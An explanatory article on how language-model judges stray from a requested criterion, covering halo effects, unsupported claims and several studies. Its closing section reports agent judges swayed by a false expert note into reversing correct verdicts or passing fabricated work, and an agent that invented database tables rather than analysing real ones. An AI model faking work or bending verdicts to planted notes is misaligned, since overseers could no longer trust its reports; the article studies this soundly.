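# Whether language models keep to the criterion when asked to evaluate one feature

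## What it means to judge a text on one feature

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can evaluate text as well as write it. A teacher can use one to grade an essay, and a developer can use one to compare the answers of two other models. A language model used this way is called a judge, and its verdict may be a score, a choice between texts or a written assessment. Often the user wants a verdict on only one feature, such as how the essay is organised or whether its sentences read well. That feature, with any definition the prompt gives, is the criterion. A judge can form a sound view of a text and still not keep to the criterion, for example by rating the essay's overall quality when asked only about its organisation.

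*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of such an evaluation, drawing on an earlier survey. The inputs are the criterion, the text, a format (one text at a time, a pair, or a longer list) and, optionally, a reference for comparison. The outputs are the result, an explanation (the judge's written reasons for its score or choice) and sometimes suggestions for improvement. A rubric is a written set of one or more criteria, often with a description of what earns each score. The source is the document that the text summarises, cites or answers. It matters a good deal whether the judge sees the source, and only some judges do.

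### A fluent summary with the facts wrong

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of machine-written news summaries on four criteria. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar, capitalisation and formatting. Coherence is how well the sentences form an organised whole. Consistency is agreement with the facts in the source. Relevance is the selection of important content, with lower ratings for redundancy.

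In one news story, a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist recorded him. A summary of the story uses plain, mostly grammatical sentences, one of which describes the entire incident as "caught on a manhole cover". Three experts rated the summary on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency.

Suppose a user gives the same summary to a language model and asks it to rate only fluency. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) contains a prompt for rating a summary on one metric. The prompt includes SummEval's definition of fluency, the article and the summary, and it allows only a score in reply. The model could use the article to find the summary's factual error, but it doesn't need the article to judge whether the sentences are grammatical, and the error shouldn't affect the score. A model that keeps to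 the criterion should give a 5 or perhaps a 4, close to the experts' 4.7.

### Four ways of leaving the criterion

Suppose the judge gives the summary a 3 and, when the user asks for reasons, writes that the sentences are readable but rather stiff. Everything in that explanation is on topic. Someone then writes a second version, with the facts right and the sentences of the same quality, and the judge gives it a 5. The factual error had lowered the first score by two points. This is an off-criterion score shift, a change in the score caused by a feature that the criterion does not cover. Only comparing the two versions reveals it, because the explanation doesn't mention the error and a strict judge might well take two points off for stiffness.

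A judge asked to rate a summary's fluency might return a 5 and explain that the sentences are grammatical and easy to read, though the summary misreports how the incident came to be recorded. The score is right and the complaint is true, but the complaint is an off-criterion remark, a statement in the explanation about a feature the criterion does not cover. Many users would be glad to have it. A person who reads the explanation can set the remark aside, but a program that collects fluency complaints from a thousand explanations will probably include the factual error among them.

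Features outside the criterion can therefore affect a judge's score even when its explanation stays on topic. The explanation can also discuss those features without any change in the score, so detecting both problems requires checking both the scores and the explanations. If the prompt allows only a score, the judge can't make off-criterion remarks, and there is no explanation to check for signs that other features affected the score.

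The judge may also ignore fluency altogether. It gives a summary a 2 because the summary contradicts the article, and it would give the same 2 however fluent the writing was. This is criterion substitution, judging a different feature in place of the one requested. It differs from a score shift, in which accuracy affects the score but fluency still counts. The difference is a matter of degree, and one score is seldom enough to tell which has occurred. A choice between two texts can be more informative. If the user asks which of two summaries is more fluent and the judge picks the clumsy, accurate one, it based the choice on something other than fluency.

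An unsupported claim is one that the material given to the judge cannot establish, whether or not it is true. An example is the judge's statement that the summary is accurate when the prompt does not include the article. That statement is off-criterion with or without the article, and for this summary it is false. Without the article it is also unsupported, and would be even if the summary were flawless.

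A judge can keep to the criterion and still make an unsupported claim. For example, a user might ask whether a summary picks out the important content of an article but forget to attach the article. If the judge says yes, its answer addresses the right question but has no basis.

### When the criterion is the problem

Judges sometimes seem to depart from a criterion when they haven't, because criteria overlap. For example, grammar is part of fluency on almost any definition, so a judge that lowers a fluency score for a wrong verb form is keeping to the criterion. But fluency covers more than grammar, so a judge asked about grammar does depart from the criterion if it takes points off for a clumsy but correct phrase.

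Which criterion covers repetition depends on how the criteria are defined. SummEval's definitions put redundancy under relevance. The instructions in *Why Do You Feel This Way?* (2022), a study of summaries of emotional social media posts, count repetitive content as a coherence error and also penalise redundancy under relevance. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) include the word "non-repetitive" in their detailed definition of fluency in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine). A repeated phrase can therefore fall under relevance, coherence or fluency. If a model mentions it when asked to judge fluency, whether the model has departed from the criterion depends on the definition in the prompt, and without a definition there may be no answer.

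Missing definitions are fairly common. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three studies of LLM judges, all using SummEval's data, asked their models about fluency. One kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which Chehbouni and colleagues regard as a term for a speech disorder. Another defined fluency with its own list, which ranged from grammar and spelling to word choice and sentence structure. The last gave no definition and asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage", which a judge could reasonably take as an instruction to compare the summaries with the source.

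Hu and colleagues distinguish two defects in definitions. A definition can be clear but at odds with how others define the same term, or it can be so vague that nobody is sure what it means. Their barest definition of fluency, which says that fluency measures whether the text is fluent, is vague in this way. A judge can follow a clear but unusual definition, and a user can hold the judge to it. A vague definition leaves the judge to fill in the meaning, so a reader who would have filled it in differently can disagree with the judge, but that doesn't mean the judge failed to follow the definition.

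People find these distinctions hard too. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), on summaries in several languages, reports that annotators using SummEval's four criteria barely agreed with one another in earlier trials and struggled to tell the criteria apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency. Better definitions help. Hu and colleagues asked 40 annotators which criteria a given flaw should affect, and with the detailed definitions the answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. It is therefore fair to fault a judge for straying from a criterion only if careful people can apply that criterion. Even the flaw in the manhole summary could affect more than one criterion. "Caught on a manhole cover" is false, but it is also an odd thing to write, and a fluency rater could reasonably lower the score slightly for it.

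*PReMISE* (2026) checks the rubric for some of this before any scoring starts. Three language models vote on whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, describes high and low scores concretely enough to apply, has a clear boundary, and can be judged from the material supplied. A question about relevance fails the last check if no article is attached, and whoever wrote the prompt is then partly to blame for an unsupported answer.

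Some prompts don't limit the judge to a single criterion. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Under a holistic rubric, the judge may give grammar, accuracy and tone any weight, so hardly anything counts as off-criterion, though the judge can still make an unsupported claim.

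### The halo effect and discriminant validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty in human raters a century ago. Thorndike (1920) studied army officers' ratings of qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. When one officer rated 137 aviation cadets, his ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character (also reported in *Procedures in employment psychology*). A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one. Three other officers showed a weaker pattern, with an average correlation of .31 between physique and intelligence. Thorndike thought the correlations "too high and too even" to reflect the men's actual qualities. The officers seemed to have formed a general impression of each man, which influenced every rating. This is called the halo effect, a term that also covers cases where one striking feature influences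 the ratings of others.

SummEval may contain a modern example of the halo effect. Five crowd workers rated every summary, as did the experts. The workers gave the manhole summary 3.4 for both fluency and consistency, while the experts' scores on the two criteria were 2.7 points apart. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that overall quality may have biased the workers' scores on each criterion. Another summary of the same story said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the workers, on the researchers' reading, mistook the repetition for a factual error. But the workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts', and careless rating would also make scores on different criteria similar. The experts also had a second round in which they could see one another's scores and discuss the contested cases. Their agreement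 rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, so the clarity of their ratings came partly from discussion.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, identified a weak point in Thorndike's inference. He had relied on common sense to judge how large the correlations ought to be, but two qualities may correlate because they really do go together. Campbell and Fiske argued that a researcher needs to measure several traits, each by several independent methods, to tell a halo from a real resemblance. They drew on a 1934 study in which schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The courtesy ratings evidently reflected the rating method much more than they reflected courtesy.

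Such data fail the requirement of discriminant validity, which is that measures of different things must be distinguishable from one another. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "One cannot define without implying distinctions", and a test can lose its claim to validity by correlating too highly with tests of something else. For a language model used as a judge, this means that its fluency scores should track independent fluency scores, such as those from experts, more closely than they track its own consistency scores. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that LLM judges meet this requirement, citing Hu and colleagues' finding that models confuse criteria.

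Capable writers tend to be good at several things together, so even accurate scores for their essays will correlate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore defines halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains, and warns that raw correlations alone are not evidence of it. A precise definition matters because "halo" has been used loosely. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating errors and found the definitions and measures inconsistent.

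Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a related requirement in terms of edits to the text. A valid judge gives the same verdict when an edit leaves the evaluated feature unchanged, and a different verdict when a small edit alters that feature. Both conditions are necessary, since a judge that gave every summary a 4 would meet the first but not the second. Neither this requirement nor discriminant validity covers explanations, so a judge could meet both with its scores and still fill its explanations with off-criterion remarks and unsupported claims.

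### What rests on the verdict

Someone who receives a score for one feature usually intends to act on it. Sunkavalli points out that the halo effect distorts the profile of strengths and weaknesses that feedback shows a student. A student whose spelling mistakes have lowered the mark for structure may spend an evening reorganising an essay that was already well organised. A judge may also make a claim it can't support, such as calling a summary accurate without having seen the article, and an editor who trusts that claim may not check the summary against the article.

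Chehbouni and colleagues note that developers also use judges in training, where the scores serve as rewards that steer another model. Suppose a rubric adds the scores for fluency and consistency. The manhole summary should get about 5 for fluency and 2 for consistency, a total of 7. If the factual error also lowers the fluency score to 3, the total is 5, and the model in training is penalized twice for one mistake. That might be tolerable, but it is worse if smooth prose raises the consistency score, because the model can then gain points for accuracy by writing false summaries fluently.

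## A grading test in which a model said an essay had no redundancy

The forum post *An Experiment on LLM Evaluation, Proxy Judgment, and Hallucination Assessment Under Constraint*, also on Substack as *When Evaluation Fails*, describes a small grading experiment. In one of five tests, the author asked a language model about the structure of two essays. The model picked one essay and added that it contained no redundant information. The author objected that the model couldn't determine this, because it didn't have the document the essay summarised. The objection is only partly right, because "redundant" has more than one meaning.

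*When Evaluation Fails* has little authority as a source. The copy on the forum LessWrong opens with a notice that it was automatically rejected under a rule against text written with language models. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to post any AI text, but an automated rejection doesn't prove that the author used a model. The experiment is still useful because an annex reproduces the essays, system prompts and answers, so readers can check most of the author's claims.

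### The essays and the five tests

The author suspected that tired graders fall back on shortcuts, such as counting citations instead of following the argument, and hypothesized that language models make the resulting errors worse, or at least don't reduce them. The author used Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, as the judge and ran it offline at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at 0.3 its answers to a repeated question can still differ.

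The essays imitate a first-year university assignment with seven questions about the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020) on *R. v. Ahmad*, a two-page plain-language summary of a ruling on entrapment in drug cases. The author gave the model neither the brief nor the grading rubric.

One essay has seven sections, each with its question as a heading. The other has the same sentences in three paragraphs, with no headings and fewer citations. For tests 4 and 5, the author added one sentence to both essays, with a citation to a second source. The sectioned essay always came first.

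| Test | Feature in the question | Difference between the essays on that feature | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One section per question | Seven headed sections against three plain paragraphs | Sectioned essay better |
| 2 | Frequency or density of citations | Eight citations against five | Sectioned essay better |
| 3 | Frequency of direct quotations | None | Sectioned essay better |
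| 4 | A reference from outside the assigned source | None | Sectioned essay worse |
| 5 | No single feature (credibility and soundness) | Not applicable | 6/10 for both |

### The answer about structure

In test 1, the author asked which essay would probably receive a higher grade "mainly because it mirrors the rubric questions" with one section for each. The model correctly chose the sectioned essay and gave its reasons in five bullet points. In the first four, it praised the headings, the separate section for each question, the match with the rubric and the easy navigation, and in two of these it also called the answers concise. In the last, it said that the essay "does not have any unnecessary or redundant information" and so keeps its focus on the questions.

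The author comments on this answer inconsistently, first calling the test a successful control in which the model neither deviated nor used outside criteria, then criticising the remark about redundancy for going beyond the instruction. The author argues that the model could call information redundant only by comparing the essay with another text, which it did not have. The author names this fault "unwarranted semantic closure", distinguishes it from hallucination in the classic sense, and guesses that the model was using a stock phrase.

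### Two readings of "redundant"

A text can be redundant because it repeats itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used this meaning when it evaluated summaries, as Dang reports in *Overview of DUC 2005*. Under its definition, a non-redundant summary does not needlessly repeat sentences or facts, or use a full name where a pronoun would do. The assessors rated this without comparing the summary with a reference summary or with the topic, but they already knew the material because they had written summaries on the same topics themselves. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual dataset of rated summaries, is a clearer example because its raters saw only the summary when they decided whether it repeated information unnecessarily.

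Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, expresses redundancy as a formula. He represents a summary S as a distribution over pieces of information, so that P_S(ω) can stand for how often piece ω occurs as a share of the whole. The entropy of the summary is H(S) = −Σ P_S(ω) log P_S(ω), which is highest when every piece occurs equally often. Redundancy is the shortfall from that maximum:

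Red(S) = H_max − H(S)

Suppose only four facts exist. A summary that gives each fact once has an entropy of 2 bits and a redundancy of 0. A summary that gives one fact four times, another twice and the other two once each has an entropy of 1.75 bits, so its redundancy is 0.25 bits. This calculation doesn't require the source document. By contrast, Peyrard's formula for relevance, Rel(S, D) = Σ P_S(ω) log P_D(ω), includes the distribution of information in the source document D. His formula for informativeness uses the reader's background knowledge in place of the source.

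"Redundant" can also mean unnecessary relative to something outside the text, and the author's objection relies on this meaning. A reader can't tell from the essay alone whether it merely repeats its source or includes details that the assignment didn't call for. Some evaluations judge redundancy against the source. SummEval's definition of relevance covers redundancy, and Fabbri and colleagues asked their raters to read the source article before scoring anything. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) gives language models a version of the same task, instructing them to compare the summary with the source and assess how much "irrelevant or redundant information" it contains. *SEAHORSE* uses both meanings. Its raters judged repetition from the summary alone but judged conciseness by how concisely the summary represented the source article.

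The model's phrase, "unnecessary or redundant", could have either meaning. If the phrase means that the essay doesn't repeat itself, the model needed only the essay as evidence, and the author is wrong to say that it had no evidence. But the claim is still doubtful, because the sectioned essay states twice that the brief gives no information about punishment and twice that the police acted on a tip. The assignment has two questions about punishment, so a student who answers both can hardly avoid some repetition, and a lenient grader might not call it unnecessary. The repetition about the tip is harder to excuse. On this reading, the model probably made a mistake about a text it had been given, rather than a claim without evidence.

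The author has a better case if the model meant that everything in the essay was necessary for the assignment. The headings show which questions the student was answering, so the model could judge roughly whether each section stayed on its question. It couldn't tell what else the rubric required or how much detail a grader would want.

On either reading, the remark is no reason to prefer the sectioned essay, because the merged essay contains the same sentences. If anything, the sectioned essay is more repetitive, since it cites the same brief eight times. The remark also falls outside the criterion, because an essay can have one section per question and still repeat itself in every section. The assessors in Dang's report scored structure and non-redundancy separately, and the participating systems generally did well on non-redundancy but very poorly on structure and coherence.

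The same answer contains a clearer example of an unsupported claim, which the author does not discuss. The model wrote that the essay "maps directly to the rubric questions", but it had never received the rubric. The claim is true, because the author wrote the sections to match the rubric. The model could have guessed it from the headings or taken it from the question, which implied that one of the essays mirrored the rubric.

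### Citations, quotations and a misread document

In test 2 the model again chose the essay that fitted the question, but it got every count wrong. It reported seven citations in six paragraphs for the sectioned essay, which has eight in seven, and six citations in six paragraphs for the merged essay, which has five in three. These errors could have mattered because the author had asked about "frequency or density", and the merged essay has more citations per paragraph, while the sectioned essay has more citations for the same sentences. The author infers that the model decided first and then produced figures to justify its choice. But a model that miscounted first and then decided could have written the same answer, so the output doesn't show which came first. The model also praised the consistent format of the citations, which is irrelevant to how many there are.

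Test 3 was about direct quotations. Both essays put the same four words or phrases in quotation marks, so they are equal on this feature, but the model chose the sectioned essay. It listed page numbers as excerpts from the source and claimed that a relevant quotation supported every answer, though the section on the punishment sought has none. It also praised the citation format again, which the author rightly counts as a failure to keep to the instruction, even though the remark is accurate for the sectioned essay.

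The essays are equal in test 4 as well, because both contain the added sentence and its citation. The model named the sectioned essay when asked which would receive a lower grade for using an outside reference. It objected that the year 2020 was "not present in the designated source", but the Supreme Court of Canada dated its brief May 29, 2020. It then wrote that the essay had no external references, which contradicts its reason for choosing that essay. It also criticized the essay for lacking outside context and critique, though the author had asked about neither.

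Tests 3 and 4 are more informative than test 1 about why the model chose as it did. The essays don't differ on the requested feature, so that feature can't explain the choice. The headings might explain test 3, but a bias towards headings would be unlikely to make the model mark the same essay down in test 4. In all four tests the model named the essay that came first, and the author never reversed the order, so it may simply have been naming whichever came first.

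Test 5 set no single criterion. The author asked about credibility and soundness, and the accompanying instructions also mentioned strengths, weaknesses and overall quality. The author lists the model's complaint about missing context as an imported criterion, but instructions this broad allow it. The model's unsupported claims are still a problem. The essay reported that the Supreme Court of Canada's two-page brief didn't identify the charge against Ahmad. The model wrote that this was wrong because the charge was on page 1, but the brief contains no formal charge. The model seems to have treated the essay's own citation of page 1 as evidence of what that page contained.

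The model also said that the essay sometimes misinterpreted the document, but it gave no example that holds up. This vaguer claim is partly true. The essay says that the brief doesn't give the precise reasons for the lower court's decision, but the Supreme Court of Canada's staff did include the trial judge's reason, which was that the police confirmed enough of the tip during the call to form a reasonable suspicion before they asked for drugs. The author didn't give the model the brief. Llama may have been trained on it, since it has been public since 2020, but the model got the charge wrong, so there is little reason to think that it was recalling the text accurately.

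Other parts of the answer can be checked without a legal document. The model said that the merged essay lacked the reference to 2020, but the essay contains it. It also said that both essays lacked originality, which the author interprets as an accusation of plagiarism against the second essay, based only on the order of submission. The complaint looks milder in the annex, where the model repeated it under issues common to both essays. Shared sentences are a fair reason to suspect copying, though they can't show who copied from whom.

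For comparison, the author gave the test 5 task to Grok 4. Grok at first refused, then called the essays' repeated "cannot be determined" answers repetitive. Llama had given the opposite verdict on nearly the same text. Grok also said that the police already had reasonable suspicion before they phoned Ahmad, but according to the Supreme Court of Canada, they formed it during the call.

### How the prompts could have produced the remarks

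The model had conflicting instructions in tests 1 to 4. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply before the user's question, told it to evaluate credibility and soundness, identify factual errors and unsupported claims, and assess overall quality. It also forbade comparing the two essays. The author's question then required a comparison on one feature only. A remark about redundancy is off-criterion for that question, but it is a normal part of assessing overall quality.

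The author reports telling the model, "for most tests", not to comment on citation density, legal validity or writing quality, but the post doesn't make clear whether this included test 1. If it did, the model arguably broke an explicit instruction when it mentioned redundancy, which could change this verdict. The system prompt in the annex contains no such instruction, and the post quotes only parts of the user prompts.

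The question was also a loose way to ask about structure, because it asked the model to predict a grade, and grades usually depend on many features. The wording also implied that one essay would score higher for the stated reason, which discouraged the model from calling a tie in tests 3 and 4. Test 3 did allow a "Roughly equal" answer, but only if neither essay made meaningful use of quotations.

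The request for three to six bullet points may have encouraged filler. There isn't much to say about the difference between seven headed sections and three plain paragraphs, and several of the bullet points in test 1 make almost the same observation. But the model wrote five bullet points in each of the four tests, when three would have been enough.

The author reports one answer per test, from a single model that is now two years old. Another run might have omitted the remark about redundancy, and five answers are too few to show how often such remarks occur. No human graders assessed the same essays under the same instructions. The author leaves that comparison to future work, yet concludes that all five tests supported the hypothesis. Showing that models amplify the errors of human graders, or fail to reduce them, requires measuring how many errors the humans make.

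Some of the remaining examples are stronger than others. The conflicting prompts partly excuse the remark about redundancy, and nothing suggests that it affected the choice in test 1, where the sectioned essay was the right answer anyway. They don't excuse the claims about the rubric in test 1 and the year in test 4. The system prompt for those tests told the model to base its evaluation "strictly on the content provided", which included neither the rubric nor the brief.

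## Claims that need evidence the judge was not given

An evaluative claim, such as the one about the unseen rubric in the grading test, has support only if the judge was given the material that would make it true or false. A guess made without that material is unsupported even if it turns out to be correct. A judge that misreads an essay it was given in full is making an ordinary mistake, which is a different problem from lacking evidence.

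The table applies the rule to eight kinds of claim. The last column gives a narrower statement that the judge could still defend without the material.

| Claim | Material the judge needs | What it could defend without that material |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not repeat itself | The whole text | "The excerpt contains no repetition." |
| The text only repeats its source | The source | "Each point appears once. Whether any of them goes beyond the article is unknown." |
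| The text is faithful to its source | The source | "The statements in the summary do not contradict one another." |
| The text is complete | The source, or a list of what the text had to cover | "The essay answers every question that it uses as a heading." |
| The idea is new | Earlier work on the subject | "The author presents the method as new and contrasts it with two older ones." |
| The text is copied | The suspected original, and dates or drafts to show who copied whom | "The style changes abruptly in the third paragraph." |
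| The facts are correct, going by general knowledge | A reliable reference for each fact | "The date differs from the one usually given and needs checking." |
| The author meant to mislead | The author's own account, or evidence of what the author knew | "The omission makes the company look better than the full figures would." |

Only the first kind of claim needs no evidence beyond the text, so the remark about redundancy in the grading test could be a mistake or an unsupported claim, depending on how it is read. The fifth kind matters most when a model reviews research papers, because "novel" is standard praise in reviews and the prompt seldom includes the earlier work needed to check it.

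A judge usually needs more evidence to praise a text than to criticize it. One paragraph of an article is enough to show that a summary gets a name wrong, but the judge can't call the summary faithful until it has checked every statement against the article. If the judge receives only the first half of a long article, it can still support a specific objection, but it can't show that the whole summary is faithful. Claims that a text has no errors, omissions or redundancy are therefore the easiest to make without enough evidence.

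Adding "appears" or "seems" doesn't solve the problem. A judge that writes "the summary appears accurate" without having seen the article still implies that it compared the two. The wordings in the last column replace such claims with ones that can be checked from the text alone. These claims can still be off-criterion. A judge told to evaluate only fluency shouldn't comment on an abrupt change of style in the third paragraph unless the change makes the text harder to read.

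### What the model remembers

A rule against claims that need evidence the judge was not given is too strict if taken literally, because a judge without a reference source could not object to an essay that puts Paris in Italy. A language model has absorbed a great deal of general knowledge in training, and a user who asks whether an answer is factually correct often wants the model to use it. What the model recalls is a kind of evidence, but the user can't inspect it, and the judge can't easily check it.

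A model's memory is more reliable for facts that thousands of documents agree on, such as where Paris is, than for the contents of one particular document, even a famous one. The model may have read reviews and summaries of a book more often than the book itself, or it may remember an earlier edition than the one the student used. It may also have learned most of a source correctly but one detail wrongly, and the wrong detail will sound just like the correct ones. Llama's false claim about the charge against Ahmad, in the grading test, may have been an error of this kind.

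A workable compromise is to let the judge use its memory to question a claim but not to confirm it. If the judge remembers that a novel ends differently than a summary says, it can tell the user to check the ending. It shouldn't certify the summary as faithful from memory. A user who wants a verdict on faithfulness should supply the source, even if every model has probably seen it.

### Mixed and insufficient evidence

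A judge can easily follow the rule if the prompt explicitly lets it leave a question undecided. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how often models use that option. The main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that annotators paired with evidence from the web. Each judge saw a claim with this evidence and chose one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough to decide. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting for 150 of the claims, insufficient for 35, and pointing one way for 100. Xu counted how often the judge answered "supports" or "refutes" when the label was "conflicting" or "not enough".

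| Judge | One-sided verdicts, insufficient evidence | One-sided verdicts, mixed evidence | One-sided verdicts, mixed evidence, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% |

The cases with insufficient evidence are the closest to an unsupported claim, because nothing in the prompt could justify either direction. Each judge still chose a direction for three to ten of the 35 claims. The sample is small, so the 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 22%. Results were worse on a second set of 250 claims, which Xu built from VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 38% of these claims when the evidence was insufficient, and equally often when it was mixed. The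 other three judges did so more often on insufficient evidence than on mixed, by 4 to 20 percentage points.

A judge can also break the rule when the evidence is complete but mixed, by giving a verdict the evidence doesn't support. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An older panel of three models, voting by majority, returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu points out that more evidence wouldn't have helped, since the panel already had both sides.

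The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The main prompt favored the "conflicting" verdict. It listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to a refutation, and gave three worked examples, all ending in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and briefly explained each, and every judge then gave a one-sided verdict on roughly six in ten of the mixed cases. Xu also tried an intermediate version that kept the definition and the instruction but dropped the list and the examples. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did about as well as with the main prompt, but the rate of one-sided verdicts rose to 61.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.7% for Mistral Small 4. Merely adding "or not enough information" to a prompt would probably give results closer to those of the neutral prompt. Even the main prompt defined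 the "not enough" verdict in a single line, so the test doesn't show how far a stronger instruction would reduce one-sided verdicts on insufficient evidence.

A judge might pick a side because it failed to notice the other one. To test this, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 mixed cases where it had returned a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases. The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they often missed the conflict even in cases they had labelled "conflicting". For the two that passed, misreading explains at most part of the problem.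 They may still have missed the conflict when they chose the verdict, since the second question directed their attention to it.

The judge's stated confidence does little to identify these cases. The older panel reported an average confidence of 0.90 when it gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence and 0.93 when its one-sided verdicts were correct. A confidence threshold high enough to remove most of the wrong verdicts would also remove many of the correct ones.

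The rates depend on the dataset's labels, and the labels for mixed evidence are unreliable. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two people labelled the same 20 claims. One thought three claims should stay unresolved, and the other chose two different claims. Some readers would call "refutes" a good answer to the claim about masks. Xu also found that nine of the 20 claims had no clear truth conditions, for example because they gave no date or depended on a word such as "unfair", so no amount of evidence could settle them. For the VitaminC cases, Xu made mixed evidence by joining passages from before and after an edit. Some of the apparent conflicts may therefore be updates, and a judge that followed the newer passage could have been right.

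### Judging from memory alone

Xu's judges at least had a way to decline. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested judges that had neither the evidence nor that option. Their study is mainly about whether a judge rates an answer differently when it can see what other models said about the question. As a check on the rating scale, they also had six judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The questions came from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and a typical one asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (A tempting wrong answer is arthritis.)

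The judges gave 97.5% of the known-correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 when they could see the correct answer, and 73.3% when they could not. General knowledge was therefore enough for the judges to rate most of the correct answers highly, but they gave more than a quarter a 3 or less. The 97.5% is weak evidence of what the judges know, because comparing an answer with a correct one is much easier than judging it from memory.

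The reply format allowed only a whole number from 1 to 5. Judges may have used some low and middling ratings to mean "I don't know", but readers could not tell these from ratings that meant "partly wrong". Guerra and colleagues also found that a statistical model of the ratings could pass the usual technical checks while the ratings separated right from wrong answers poorly, so scores can look orderly even when the judges lacked the means to determine them.

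### Judges that can look for themselves

Some judges can gather evidence beyond what the prompt contains. An agent judge is a language model with tools, so it can open files, run tests, query a database or search the web before it gives a verdict on another agent's work. For such a judge, the rule should instead apply to the evidence it has actually examined, since a file it never opened can't support its verdict.

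Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether agent judges stick to their own findings. They ran four models on five sets of tasks, first without any hint and then with a false note in the instructions. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work, and the note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached by itself. After seeing it, the judges reversed about a quarter of their correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least susceptible overall and Claude Opus 4.7 the most.

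To find out why, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each judge's behaviour with and without the note. Their instructions sorted the judges' faults into three categories. A judge hallucinates if it asserts a fact that its own observations don't support. It over-trusts the note if it reads a real requirement of the task more strictly or reinterprets evidence it actually has. The third category covers judges that stopped investigating too soon.

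One task was to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that every file was in the right folder, but failed the work because it assumed the official checker would look in another directory. It had no evidence for this, and its own commands had shown that it was already in the directory under evaluation.

Another task was to identify five musical instruments in the Metropolitan Museum. The agent called one of them a huqin, while the museum's title for it is "Erhu". Two judges, only one of which had the note, looked up the same records and learned that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. The judge without the note usually accepted the answer, and the judge with the note rejected it because the name was not exact. Both applied the requirement to identify the instruments correctly. The note was a bad reason for the second judge to be harsher, but that judge didn't make anything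 up.

The hallucination category also includes requirements that the judge invents. In a text-editing task, the agent had to write three macros (stored sequences of commands) that were distinct and not empty. A judge with the false note took off points because two of the macros were trivial. The judge could see the macros and was right about them, but it had added a requirement, so better evidence wouldn't have fixed the score.

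A judge with access to the evidence may still not check it. In one task, an agent was supposed to analyse the existing records in a company database, but it made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Two judges saw the same list of tables, which included the real ones. One queried the real tables, found 300,024 employees and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. The other, which had a note saying the work was complete, looked only at the invented tables and gave it 95.

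Under the instructions, an assertion also counts as unsupported if the judge draws it from outside knowledge after its tools fail. A judge without any note did something close to this when it checked an answer about the film director Ari Aster. The answer said that Aster's published list of favourite Criterion releases included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked the judge, and the judge passed the answer after remarking that the films it couldn't verify were "well-known Criterion titles". That didn't show that the film was on Aster's list. When the same model was given a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, which didn't include the film. The note helped here because it led the judge to look for evidence.

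Three people independently classified 97 cases in which the note had turned a correct verdict on task success into a wrong one. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to too little investigation and 9% to hallucination. The language models that did the same classification found hallucination 26 times, while the people found it nine times. A model may confuse a harsh interpretation with an invented fact, so anyone who uses one to count unsupported claims should compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

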